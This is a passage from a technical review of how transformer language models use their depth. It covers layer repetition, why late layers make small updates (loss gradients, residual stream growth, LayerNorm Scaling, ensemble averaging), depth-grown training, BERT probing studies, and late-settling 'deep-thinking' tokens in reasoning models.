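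This made repetition safer but brought only small gains. In the 28-layer Qwen3 1.7B, repeating the middle four layers in this way raised average accuracy over 16 tests by 0.55 points, repeating six lowered it by 0.82 points, and repeating all 28 lowered it by 27.7 points. Lys and colleagues instead averaged the vectors from successive passes. This raised Gemma 2 2B's score on the pronoun test from 68.75 to 69.53 per cent, which is within the margin of error of about 1.3 points. Most of their other gains were also within the margin of error.

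Training the model to use the repeated layers could make more difference. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) compared Qwen3.5 models trained to repeat a block with models given the same training without repetition. Repetition raised the 0.8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on math problems from 44.2 to 48.3 per cent. It brought no significant gain to the models with 4 or 9 billion parameters, although they still had room to improve. Part of the small model's gain came from finishing answers before the token limit. Ending the reasoning in time and asking for an answer raised the small model without repetition to 54 per cent, but the repeating model still led by about 2.5 points when it was treated the same way.

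*Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) reports larger and more consistent gains in six models on nine math and programming tests. Its method adds connections that let each repeated layer receive the results of earlier passes. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) trained different four-layer blocks of a 24-layer model to repeat. The best blocks were usually within layers 8 to 15 (counting from 0), the middle third of the model. Because training changes the layers, such gains show which blocks can learn to use a second pass, but they are weaker evidence about what those layers did before training.

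## Why does training leave the later layers with small changes to make?

Deleting late layers damages some abilities, so training does give these layers work to do. But they mostly make small changes, and researchers have proposed three main reasons for this.

| Explanation | Why late changes are small | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Even slight improvements to the next-token prediction lower the loss | Training on a different target changes how the model uses its late layers |
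| Growth of the stream | Each layer adds its update to a longer vector than the layer before | Limiting the growth makes late layers matter more |
| Averaging | Many layers make similar, imperfect corrections | Loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, and the order of the layers matters little |

All three explanations could be true at once, and all fit the small updates that Csordás and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 70B. To tell them apart, researchers have to change one factor, train a new model and see whether its late layers behave differently.

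### Small improvements still lower the loss

Training computes the loss from the last layer's prediction alone. If a late layer preserves what "The Statue of Liberty" refers to, this lowers the loss only when it helps to predict a token. Making the correct token more probable lowers the loss even when that token already ranks first. For example, raising the probability of "New" from 84 to 86 per cent lowers it by about 0.02.

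Training pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of 1 − P, where P is the token's current probability. This push is 0.16 when P is 84 per cent and 0.01 when P is 99 per cent, so it shrinks but never reaches zero. Where several words could follow, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows. Csordás and colleagues call it surprising and seemingly wasteful that models use half their capacity for this matching, since most practical tasks depend only on the few most probable tokens.

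The training objective explains why refinement is useful, but not why it should take up half the layers. An 80-layer model could instead compute new intermediate results up to layer 75 and prepare its prediction in the last five.

Csordás and colleagues tested the role of the training objective by training models with 244 million parameters on math problems. Some models were trained to predict both the question, whose text is largely unpredictable, and the answer, which follows from it. Others were trained to predict only the answer. To see how late in the network a token still mattered, the researchers replaced its vector at one layer with an uninformative average and measured how much the predicted answer changed. Models trained to predict only the answer used more of their layers to process it. On a set of longer multiplication and division problems, the standard transformer got 48 per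 cent right when trained to predict only the answers and 41 per cent when trained to predict the questions as well.

This is a causal test, because the models differed only in what they had to predict. It supports the idea that modelling unpredictable text takes up layers that could otherwise work on the answer. But the comparison of depth rests on four examples, and ordinary text doesn't divide neatly into predictable and unpredictable parts.

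### A longer stream is harder to turn

Most current language models normalise the input to each attention or feed-forward step but not its output, a design called pre-norm. At the start of training, this gives the outputs of all layers the same expected size.

Suppose that the embedding and every layer's update have length 1 and point in independent random directions. The stream that enters layer l is then the sum of l such vectors, u(1) to u(l), and its squared length is

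|h(l)|² = Σ |u(i)|² + 2 Σ u(i) · u(j), with the second sum over all pairs i < j

The first sum equals l. The products in the second are as often positive as negative, so they average zero. The stream's typical length is therefore √l, and

relative size of the update = 1/√l

| Layer | Length of the stream | Relative size of the update | Angle by which it turns the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 27° |
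| 16 | 4 | 1/4 | 14° |
| 64 | 8 | 1/8 | 7° |

Layer 64 would need an update of length 4 to turn the stream as far as layer 4 does, and one of about length 8 to overwrite what the stream contains. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses this derivation to explain why late layers in trained models write longer updates.

Training can make a late layer's updates larger by increasing the layer's weights, but most training procedures also include weight decay, which limits this growth by pulling every weight towards zero. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that models get around this limit through the normalisation's gain, a trained factor that multiplies the normalised input. In Llama 3.1 70B, the updates grew with depth, but apparently more slowly than the residual stream, so training seems to have only partly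 compensated for the stream's growth.

The simple model predicts that most of the decline comes early, though, whereas in Llama it came near the middle. In the prediction, the relative size of the updates falls from 1 at layer 1 to 0.16 at layer 40, and then only to 0.11 at layer 80. Growth can make late updates small, but something else must determine where the drop occurs.

### The curse of depth

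Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame pre-norm for the weak contribution of deep layers. They look at how a layer's output responds to a small change in its input x. With f for the attention or feed-forward step,

∂output/∂x = I + ∂f(Norm(x))/∂x

The identity matrix I stands for the part of the change that passes straight through. The other term describes how the step responds to the change. It shrinks as the stream grows, because the normalisation divides by σ, the standard deviation of the stream's entries. If σ is 10 instead of 1, the same change in the stream alters the step's input a tenth as much.

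This would also help explain why skipping one late layer of Llama hardly affected the updates of the layers above it. The missing update is small compared with the residual stream, so those layers receive almost the same normalised input.

The size of the effect depends on how fast the stream grows. The paper's abstract describes the growth of the variance σ² as exponential, but the proof only places it between linear and exponential. With linear growth, as in the simple model above, σ increases eightfold by layer 64. If σ² were e^l, σ would already be about 148 at layer 10. The proof also assumes that the vectors and weights are independent and normally distributed, which describes a model better before training than after it.

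The experiments provide more direct evidence. Sun and colleagues trained two 12-layer models with 130 million parameters that differed only in the position of the normalisation:

pre-norm: x + f(Norm(x))

post-norm: Norm(x + f(x))

Post-norm, which the original transformer used, rescales the stream after every addition, which keeps it from growing. In the pre-norm model, most layers after the first could be removed one at a time with barely any loss of accuracy on a set of science questions. In the post-norm model, the deeper layers mattered most and the early ones little. The position of the normalisation therefore affects which layers the model relies on, at least in small models. But it also changes how the training signal travels back through the layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stream's length.

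Sun and colleagues then proposed a remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, which keeps pre-norm but shrinks the input to each step according to its layer number l:

scaled input = Norm(h) / √l

In the 130-million-parameter model, this reduced the variance of the last layer's output from up to 175 to about 25. It also lowered perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, in every model tested:

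| Parameters | Training tokens | Perplexity with pre-norm | Perplexity with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

The last row corresponds to a 0.08 drop in loss. In a separate run with 7 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. Removing deep layers also damaged the scaled 130-million-parameter model more than the ordinary one, which suggests that scaling had made those layers more useful.

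It is less clear why the remedy should have this effect. In the simple model, suppose that scaling layer l's input by 1/√l scales its output by the same factor. The stream entering layer 64 would then have a length of 2.4 and the layer's update a length of 1/8, so the update's relative size would be about 0.05, less than half of what it was without scaling. Late layers would therefore turn the stream even less at the start of training, and any greater contribution would have to come from what they learned afterwards.

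Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, found that the later layers contributed less to future predictions with LayerNorm Scaling than without it. They trained models with 360 million parameters on 200 billion tokens and models with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion, far more tokens than most of the models in the table were trained on. LayerNorm Scaling lowered the loss of the smaller model from 2.18 to 2.16 but left the larger one slightly worse, at 1.97 instead of 1.96. Like Csordás and colleagues, they skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later predictions. They then averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by its layer's effect, to get a "depth score", which was lower with LayerNorm Scaling than in the ordinary model. The gains that Sun and colleagues measured may therefore fade with longer training,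 or come from something other than a greater contribution by the late layers.

Experiments with deeper models also suggest that growth in variance is only part of the problem. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained pre-norm models of the same width but different depths. The deeper models had higher variance at the last layer and less effective layers, as the growth explanation predicts. But they also had more parameters, so depth wasn't the only difference.

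*LayerRoPE* (2026) tested models with up to 512 layers, using the same learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, for every method. Pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, though the 512-layer result comes from a single run. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, and post-norm models failed to train at 192 layers or more. These two methods still broke down when each used its own best learning rate. The results suggest that the growing stream is not the only obstacle, because the methods that limit its growth did worse than pre-norm as layers were added.

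Post-norm can also make training unstable. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) argues for returning to it because it keeps the training signal strong in deep layers, but acknowledges that this signal can vary wildly in very deep models. Sun and colleagues trained a post-norm model with 1 billion parameters that ended with a perplexity of 1,391, so it had learned almost nothing. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), the report on a large model from Huawei, describes a compromise that also normalises the output of each step before adding it, with gains that start out smaller in deeper networks. This compromise is meant to keep training stable, but a model can train stably without making much use of its late layers.

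### Many layers averaging out their errors

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, asked how much each additional layer improves a model's predictions. They took about 200 results from Chinchilla, a study that trained many language models of different sizes, and fitted the formula

loss = a/m^α + b/n^β + c/D^γ + L₀

Here m is the width of the stream, n the number of layers and D the amount of training text. L₀ is the loss that remains however large the model and its training set are. The exponent for depth, β, was 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 without the first and last layers, which behave differently. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss due to limited depth.

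If that part were 0.2 with 20 layers, it would be 0.05 with 80. Adding a 21st layer would reduce it by about 0.01, but adding an 81st would reduce it by only 0.0006. Layers added to an already deep stack would look almost redundant, even though training would still reward them.

Liu and colleagues considered three ways a model might use its layers. One is *compositional assembly*, in which each layer builds more abstract features from those below. If models worked this way, simple inputs should need fewer layers, and their representations should stop changing early. In Pythia-410m, this happened for only 0.4 per cent of tokens, mostly the first tokens of documents. For the rest, the middle layers each rotated the residual stream by a similar, small angle. This angle was smaller in deeper models, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

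In *procedural assembly*, the stream follows a smooth path, and more layers divide that path into finer steps. Neighbouring updates should then point in similar directions, but in the language models they were only weakly related. This account also predicts the wrong exponent for how loss falls with depth. With n layers, the error from replacing a curve with straight steps is about 1/n² per layer. If these errors are independent, their sum grows with the square root of their number, so the total error is √n × 1/n², or n^(−3/2). The loss depends on the square of a small error, so it should fall as 1/n³.

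The third possibility is *ensemble averaging*, in which many layers estimate the same correction and their errors partly cancel. Suppose n layers each make an independent estimate X with variance s². Variances of independent estimates add, and dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², so

Var[(X₁ + … + X_n)/n] = n · s² / n² = s²/n

For example, suppose the ideal correction raises the score of "New" by 3 relative to "Manhattan", and each layer's estimate is typically off by 2. The average of four estimates is typically off by 1, and the average of sixteen by 0.5. The squared error falls from 4 with one layer to 1 with four and 0.25 with sixteen, and the loss due to depth falls in proportion.

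Liu and colleagues tested whether these mechanisms produce the expected exponents by training small networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When the large network's layers were all identical, its stream followed a smooth path, and the exponent approached 3 once the small networks had finished training. When its layers had independent random weights, the exponent stayed near 1, and the small networks' updates resembled those in language models.

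This is a causal test for the small networks because the researchers controlled the process that the networks had to imitate. For language models, the evidence is consistent with averaging but doesn't establish it. The smooth process also gave an exponent near 1 early in training, or when the large network's predictions were very confident. Liu and colleagues discount this result as a sign of incomplete training, and acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same pattern. The fit to the Chinchilla data is also weaker evidence because the wider models in that collection tend to be deeper, so the formula has to separate the effects of width and depth when the two mostly vary together.

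Still, the measured angles suggest that growth of the residual stream isn't the whole explanation. If the update at layer l had relative size 1/√l, the average over a model with n layers would be about 2/√n. Four times as many layers would then halve the average angle, whereas the relation Liu and colleagues found would cut it to a quarter.

Averaging explains why a typical layer makes small changes, but it applies to nearly the whole stack and doesn't predict a break halfway up. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups with different jobs, with averaging inside each group. This fits the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B, which depend little on one another but still affect the prediction. Kapl and colleagues also found that reversing four consecutive late layers in an ordinary model did fairly little damage. It should have done much more if each layer had depended on the output of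 the one before.

### Why attention might make layers alike

Averaging helps only if layers do similar jobs but make different errors. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, trace this to the softmax that turns attention scores into weights. They gave small models a list of input vectors with numerical labels and asked for the label of a new input. The easy task was to copy the label of the closest input in the list, and the difficult task was to average the labels of the two closest.

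They compared softmax attention with linear attention, which uses the raw scores as weights and can't fully exclude irrelevant inputs:

| Task | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one label | Loss falls with depth, at a rate that depends on the data | One layer solves the task |
| Average two labels | Loss levels off after one or two layers | Loss falls roughly as 1/n towards a much lower floor |

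The ideal weights in the difficult task are one half for each of the two closest inputs and zero for all others. Softmax varies smoothly with the scores, so a layer can concentrate on the right inputs but rarely gives them exactly equal weight. Different layers miss by different amounts, and averaging removes part of the error:

loss = C + (A − C)/n

A is the average squared error of a single layer, and C is the part of that error that all the layers share. If A is 4 and C is 1, the loss is 4 with one layer, 1.75 with four and about 1.19 with sixteen. The loss never falls below 1, because averaging can't remove an error that every layer makes.

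Replacing the type of attention tests causation in these models, but the result also depends a good deal on their design. In the main experiment, every layer reads the same unchanged inputs and supplies 1/n of the output, so the model is an average by construction. Peng and colleagues report similar signs in versions closer to a standard transformer, but caution that the mechanism may not operate in full language models. Softmax attention also cannot be the only source of inverse-depth scaling, because the small networks that Liu and colleagues trained had no attention.

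### Training models to use more of their depth

In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights, so a skill stored in layer 5 is not available at layer 25 unless training also develops it there. A universal transformer avoids this by applying the same weights repeatedly. Csordás and colleagues included a universal transformer, MoEUT, in their experiment with math questions and answers. It used more of its layers for the answer than the standard transformer did, even when it also had to learn the questions. The effect was stronger when it had to learn only the answers.

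Using more layers did not always produce better answers. When the models were trained to predict the questions as well as the answers, MoEUT scored 36 per cent on the longer multiplication and division problems, below the standard transformer's 41 per cent. When they were trained to predict only the answers, MoEUT scored 63 per cent and the standard transformer 48 per cent. The training objective and the architecture both seem to matter, and changing both had the largest effect.

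Peng and colleagues suggest that shared layers might keep the benefits of averaging with fewer parameters. That would require successive passes to make different errors. If a layer with the same weights received the same input twice, it would make the same error twice, and averaging would not reduce it. The input therefore has to change enough between passes to change the error.

Kapl and colleagues added layers to their models in stages during training. They began with four layers. At each later stage, they copied four layers from the middle of the model, inserted the copies there and continued training, so that the copies could develop differently. They used an existing method, MIDAS, and their own variant, LIDAS, which chooses the layers to copy more symmetrically around the middle. The finished models had the same architecture as models trained at full depth from the start, but needed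 about 23 per cent less computation to train.

Among the 24-layer models, the grown ones had higher depth scores than the ordinary one. The researchers also used a tuned lens to read answers from each layer on a task in which the model is given the values of several variables and must report one of them. The ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising until the last layer.

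| Model with 1.7 billion parameters | Loss | Math word problems, % correct | Copying and variable tasks, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.8 | 34.8 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0 | 44.4 |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1 | 40.9 |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6 | 47.3 |

The ordinary and grown models had the same objective, pre-norm design and weight decay, so these factors alone don't force the late layers into a minor role. The path training takes also affects their role. Kapl and colleagues think copying layers makes the model more likely to repeat similar computations at different depths, much as sharing weights does, though the copies don't have to stay identical.

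It is uncertain whether heavier use of the late layers caused the better scores. LayerNorm Scaling improved the copying and variable tasks by almost 10 points, more than MIDAS did, even though the model trained with it relied on its late layers less than the ordinary model. The nearly equal losses also help explain why standard training doesn't more often produce models that use their late layers for reasoning. Such models are hardly any better at predicting the next token than models that use those layers for small corrections.

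## Do the layers form a hierarchy, with harder problems solved deeper?

On the hierarchical view, layers build on the results of the layers below them. Early layers identify words, later ones work out how the words relate grammatically, and layers above those use the grammar to determine what the sentence means. Grammar should therefore become readable before meaning. But this order doesn't establish a hierarchy, because grammar could become readable at layer 5 and meaning at layer 15 even if layer 15 made no use of the grammar. If the layers do form a hierarchy, removing the grammatical information should also disrupt the meaning.

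On this view, harder problems should also need more layers. A layer can use only what earlier layers have written, so if each step of a problem depends on the one before, each step needs a later layer. To continue "The capital of the country where the Statue of Liberty stands is", a model might get from the statue to the United States, and from there to "Washington". The second lookup then has to happen in a later layer than the first, and a question with four such steps should need later layers than one with two.

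### Grammar before meaning in BERT

The best-known evidence for the order comes from BERT, a model trained to restore hidden words. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) left BERT's weights unchanged and trained probes on eight labelling tasks. These ranged from identifying a word's part of speech to deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

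To find the depth at which BERT resolves each task, they trained a series of probes. One could use only the word embeddings, the next could also use layer 1, the next layers 1 and 2, and so on. With S(l) for the score of the probe that can use everything up to layer l,

gain(l) = S(l) − S(l−1)

expected layer = Σ l · gain(l) / Σ gain(l)

Suppose a probe scores 80 with the embeddings alone, then 88, 90 and 92 as layers 1, 2 and 3 are added. The gains are 8, 2 and 2, so the expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 2)/12 = 1.5.

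In the 24-layer BERT, information about parts of speech appeared in the earliest layers, followed by phrases, grammatical relations between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Tenney and colleagues found the same order when they gave a probe all the layers at once and measured how much weight it put on each. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the model.

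The two measures gave different depths. The gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, but most of the probes' weight was on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think that simple statistics are enough to classify many cases many layers before the hard cases are resolved. With the embeddings alone, the probes got 89 per cent of the part-of-speech tags right.

Individual sentences also departed from the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on the 12-layer BERT first labelled "toronto" as a place. After the semantic-role probe identified "toronto" as the thing being smoked, the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. In a strict pipeline, the model would have determined what kind of thing "toronto" was before determining its role.

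In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) compared tasks on single words with tasks on whole sentences. They trained a linear classifier on each layer of BERT and XLNet, both 12-layer models, and counted a layer as redundant for a task if its classifier did at least 99 per cent as well as one that could use all the layers. Up to 11 layers of BERT met this standard for tasks on single words, but only higher layers met it for tasks on sentences. No single layer of BERT met it when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

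This fits the hierarchical view, but the comparison is flawed. Dalvi and colleagues used the original models for the word tasks, but for the sentence tasks they used models further trained on the task itself, and read the result from a special token that represents the whole sentence. They considered this training essential because the token doesn't represent the sentence well without it, but the training may also have moved the answer into the upper layers.

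### What the probes leave open

Other researchers heavily contested the idea of a pipeline in BERT, as *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) recounts, because a probe may learn the property itself instead of finding it in the model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which a complex enough probe with enough data could learn anything from any large vector. The order of the tasks might then reflect how much of each task the probe can learn by itself. Tenney and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring gains over the embeddings, but a probe could still complete a half-finished result from layer 5.

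The results also depend somewhat on which linguistic theory the annotators followed, according to *How is BERT surprised?* (2021). *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) notes that even part-of-speech tagging can require different kinds of abstraction for different tags, so a single average layer for the task may hide large differences between tags.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested what BERT uses by deleting a property from one layer's vectors and measuring how much worse the model then predicted words. When the model could see the words, deleting the part of speech did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, even though a probe could read it with more than 80 per cent accuracy at every layer. When the words were hidden, the deletion did the most damage at layer 3. For types of named entity, the last layers mattered most, which is closer to what Tenney and colleagues found.

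So the layer where a property becomes readable can be far from the layer where removing it does the most harm. Deleting grammatical information near the top of BERT still harmed its predictions, presumably because the choice of a word depends on its part of speech. This suggests that the model uses grammar for more than working out meaning.

The evidence of dependence is better for the very first step, in which a model combines pieces of words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) used patching to locate this step in layer 1 of Llama 2 7B. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces of a word to the last one, passing it from piece to piece if necessary. The feed-forward step then combines that signal with the last piece's own embedding. The feed-forward step therefore depends on what attention has just written, as a hierarchy requires. But the process is complete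 by layer 1, so it provides little evidence about the layers above.

### Refinement, or construction followed by conversion

The main alternative to a hierarchy is iterative refinement, the view that each layer moves the vector a little closer to a good prediction of the next token. If so, no layer depends on a particular intermediate result from the one below, and neighbouring layers should be nearly interchangeable. This is consistent with the finding that swapping two middle layers does little harm, and with the evidence that similar layers average out their errors. But it doesn't easily explain why removing the first layer is catastrophic, or why some middle layers represent concepts found in neither the prompt nor the output.

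A mixed view assigns construction to the lower layers and conversion into output to the upper ones. The four stages proposed by Lad and colleagues are a detailed version:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine pieces of words and names | Attention favours the previous five tokens; the model breaks without its first layer |
| Feature engineering | Build features from the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens gets hardly any closer to the final prediction |
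| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate tokens | From about halfway, the lens approaches the final prediction and prediction neurons appear |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features and candidates that would disturb the prediction | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

To identify the two kinds of neuron, Lad and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights w by the unembedding, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's score:

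effect on token v = w · u_v

A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and hardly affects the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a few. Prediction neurons were most common about 85 per cent of the way through the model. They became rarer from about 90 per cent, but the lens's output kept moving towards the final prediction, in some models faster than before. Lad and colleagues suspect that suppression neurons, which are most common in the final layers, take over at that point.

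They call the third stage ensembling because they think the model predicts the next token by adding up contributions from many neurons. To test this, they trained probes to detect from neuron activity whether the next token would be "ing". Probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. This shows that the information is spread over several neurons, but it is weak evidence that the model adds up their contributions, because extra inputs usually help a probe however the model uses them.

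Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that several stages can occur at once. Their models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and their averages over many tokens can hide what happens to any particular token. Csordás and colleagues also question whether less attention to the previous five tokens shows that later layers combine less information. Those layers might combine information from further away or from a wider range of tokens.

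The four stages are hierarchical mainly in the first half of the layers, where features of the context build on words and names. The last stage cleans up a prediction instead of building something more abstract from it. If this account is right, harder problems could still use more of the layers in the first half, or cause conversion to start at a later layer.

### The depth score on harder problems

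Csordás and colleagues looked for such a shift in Llama 3.1 with their depth score. With e(l) for the effect that skipping layer l at earlier tokens has on the computation at later ones, the formula is:

depth score = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (4 + 6 + 6 + 4)/10 = 2. If a harder problem raised the last effect from 1 to 3, the score would rise to 28/12, or about 2.3. If it instead doubled all four effects, the score would stay at 2. The score therefore detects a shift to later layers, but not a proportional increase in every layer's effect.

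The score did not rise with difficulty on MATH, a collection of difficult math problems sorted by level, or with the number of steps from fact to fact needed to answer questions in MQuAKE. Each level had only 20 examples, which is enough to rule out a large shift but could miss a small one. The score also leaves out the late layers' work on the token the model is currently predicting.

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025), the question is whether larger models, or models trained for long reasoning, use more of their layers. The study covers Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the DeepSeek-R1 versions of the same models, which write out long solutions before answering. It uses three definitions of effective depth:

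- the layer where the average cosine between updates and the stream turns from negative to positive, so that layers start to strengthen what is there instead of erasing it
- the layer where the logit lens's divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3

Dividing by the number of layers gives a ratio. The table shows the first two ratios on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students:

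| Parameters | Layers | Cosine, base model | Cosine, reasoning model | Lens divergence, base model | Lens divergence, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Training for long reasoning hardly changes either ratio. Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do better because they write more, not because they compute more deeply at each token. When a model writes "12" as an intermediate result, the number becomes an input token, and the model can use all its layers again for the next step.

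Hu and colleagues also describe the ratio as stable across model sizes, though in this table it rises somewhat with size. The two smallest models have the same number of layers, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of depth. The measures can also vary widely between tests. On GSM8K's school-level word problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model had a lens ratio of 0.07, compared with 0.75 and 0.89 on the other two tests. Hu and colleagues acknowledge some instability.

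They found no consistent effect of difficulty either. HellaSwag, the test of text continuations, was the easiest of their three tests. By the cosine measure, effective depth was greater on GSM8K than on HellaSwag in seven of the twelve models and smaller in two. But it rose in three models and fell in four from GSM8K to the much harder AIME problems. If difficulty were the cause, the second comparison should show a clearer rise than the first. The difference between HellaSwag and GSM8K may instead arise because the two tests use different kinds of text.

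### When the intermediate answer comes too late

The average over a whole problem could hide a sequence of steps, so Csordás and colleagues also examined single examples in Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced one token's vector at a time with an average, as in their training experiment. If doing this from some layer upwards doesn't affect the answer, the model has already used the information it needs from that token. If the model solved arithmetic with several operations step by step, the later numbers should affect the answer until deeper layers, because the model can't use them until it has computed the earlier result. But all the numbers affected the answer about equally until the middle of the model, and then stopped affecting it at the same point. The result for a question with two factual steps was less clear, though there was again no sign that the second half of the model did useful work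 on the question's tokens.

Language models can still take one step after another. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the question about the colour of Mars, the planet appeared in the Jacobian lens readout before "red" did. Csordás and colleagues found sequences of steps in Llama too, although not for solving harder problems. They subtracted one layer's output from the input of a single later layer and checked whether the later layer's update changed. In a few pairs of layers, not always close together, the later layer depended strongly on the earlier one across tokens. The pattern resembles induction heads, which need one layer to record which token came before and a later layer to use that record.

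A model can still fail a two-step question if it finds the first answer in too late a layer. Suppose it doesn't identify the country in the question as the United States until layer 20, but capitals are retrieved in layers 10 to 18. Each layer runs only once and has its own weights, so the model has already passed the layers it needs. It may store both facts and still be unable to combine them.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues' results with two-step questions on Vicuna 13B fit this account. Inserting the company's vector where the second step needed it worked best at fairly low layers, so the later layers could process the company from the start. However, the insertion replaced a long description with a single vector, which may have made the question easier in other ways. A stricter test would find the layer where the first answer becomes usable in each question and check whether failures are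 more common when that layer is higher.

The transformer architecture allows a hierarchy in which later layers handle later steps. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on math problems, all of them, including the standard transformer, used more layers for deeper computations. A pretrained Llama model that they trained further on such problems mostly did not. The reason seems to be either that ordinary pretraining doesn't produce this hierarchy or that further training comes too late to change how the model uses its layers.

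### Predictions that settle late

Other experiments seem to show the opposite, with harder tokens taking more layers. In the tuned-lens readouts of Gupta and colleagues, function words such as "the" became the top prediction at much earlier layers than nouns and verbs did. At layer 10, the lens's top token matched the model's final prediction almost twice as often when that prediction was a function word or punctuation as when it was a content word.

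Gupta and colleagues found a similar difference within answers. When Pythia-6.9B recalled a fact with a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token became the top-ranked prediction at about layer 27 of 32 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Single-token answers became the top-ranked prediction at about layer 15. They suggest that the first token of a longer answer is harder because the model also has to anticipate the rest.

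It is easier to explain why the later tokens appear at earlier layers. Once the text contains "New York", the model can predict "City" from those two words without recalling anything about the statue. The three averages also come from different sets of questions, because Gupta and colleagues included only correct predictions, 409 for the first token and 924 for the third. Early readouts also favor function words, which are close to a default guess, and this partly explains their place in the order.

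Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, used late settling to measure how much effort a reasoning model puts into an answer. At each layer l, they compared the logit lens's probabilities p(l) with the final probabilities p(L), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(l) = H[(p(L) + p(l))/2] − H[p(L)]/2 − H[p(l)]/2

H is the entropy. D is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and largest if they share no tokens. A token settles at the first layer where D falls to 0.5 or below, and counts as a "deep-thinking token" if this happens in roughly the last 15 per cent of the layers. In the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B, that means layer 31 or later. In an example answer from this model, words like "and" and "is" settled early, while the final answer and the tokens after "=" settled late. The answer, "13", settled earlier when it appeared again, perhaps because the model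 could copy it.

They sampled 25 responses per question from eight model variants on four collections of hard math and science problems. Responses with a larger share of deep-thinking tokens were more likely to be correct. The correlation averaged 0.69 over the 32 combinations of model and collection, and it was negative in only two of them. The number of tokens in a response had an average correlation of −0.59 with accuracy, so longer responses tended to be less accurate.

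These correlations make the relationship look stronger than it is in individual responses. Chen, Peng and colleagues sorted the responses into five groups and correlated the groups' average accuracy with their share of deep-thinking tokens. If accuracy rose evenly from 60 to 64 per cent over five equally spaced groups, the correlation would be 1, even though the measure would be little help in predicting whether a single response was correct.

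A more practical test used deep-thinking tokens to choose among 48 responses to the same question. GPT-OSS-120B scored 94.7 per cent on AIME 2025 when the majority vote included only the half of the responses with the most deep-thinking tokens, judged from the first 50 tokens of each, and 92.7 per cent when it included all of them. With 30 questions, the difference is less than one question on average, so the clearer benefit is that the method roughly halved the number of tokens generated.

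The study links late settling to better responses, but none of this evidence shows that harder problems settle deeper. If they did, problems with many late-settling tokens would tend to be the ones models get wrong, and the correlation between late settling and accuracy would be weaker or negative.

Late settling also differs from what the depth score measures, because a prediction can take many layers to settle without any layer using an intermediate result. If every layer closes a fifth of the gap between the current scores and the final ones, a token that starts with a gap of 2 gets below 1 after four layers, while one that starts with a gap of 10 needs eleven. The second token is harder and settles later, but all the layers do the same kind of work. Iterative refinement therefore predicts late settling for difficult tokens.

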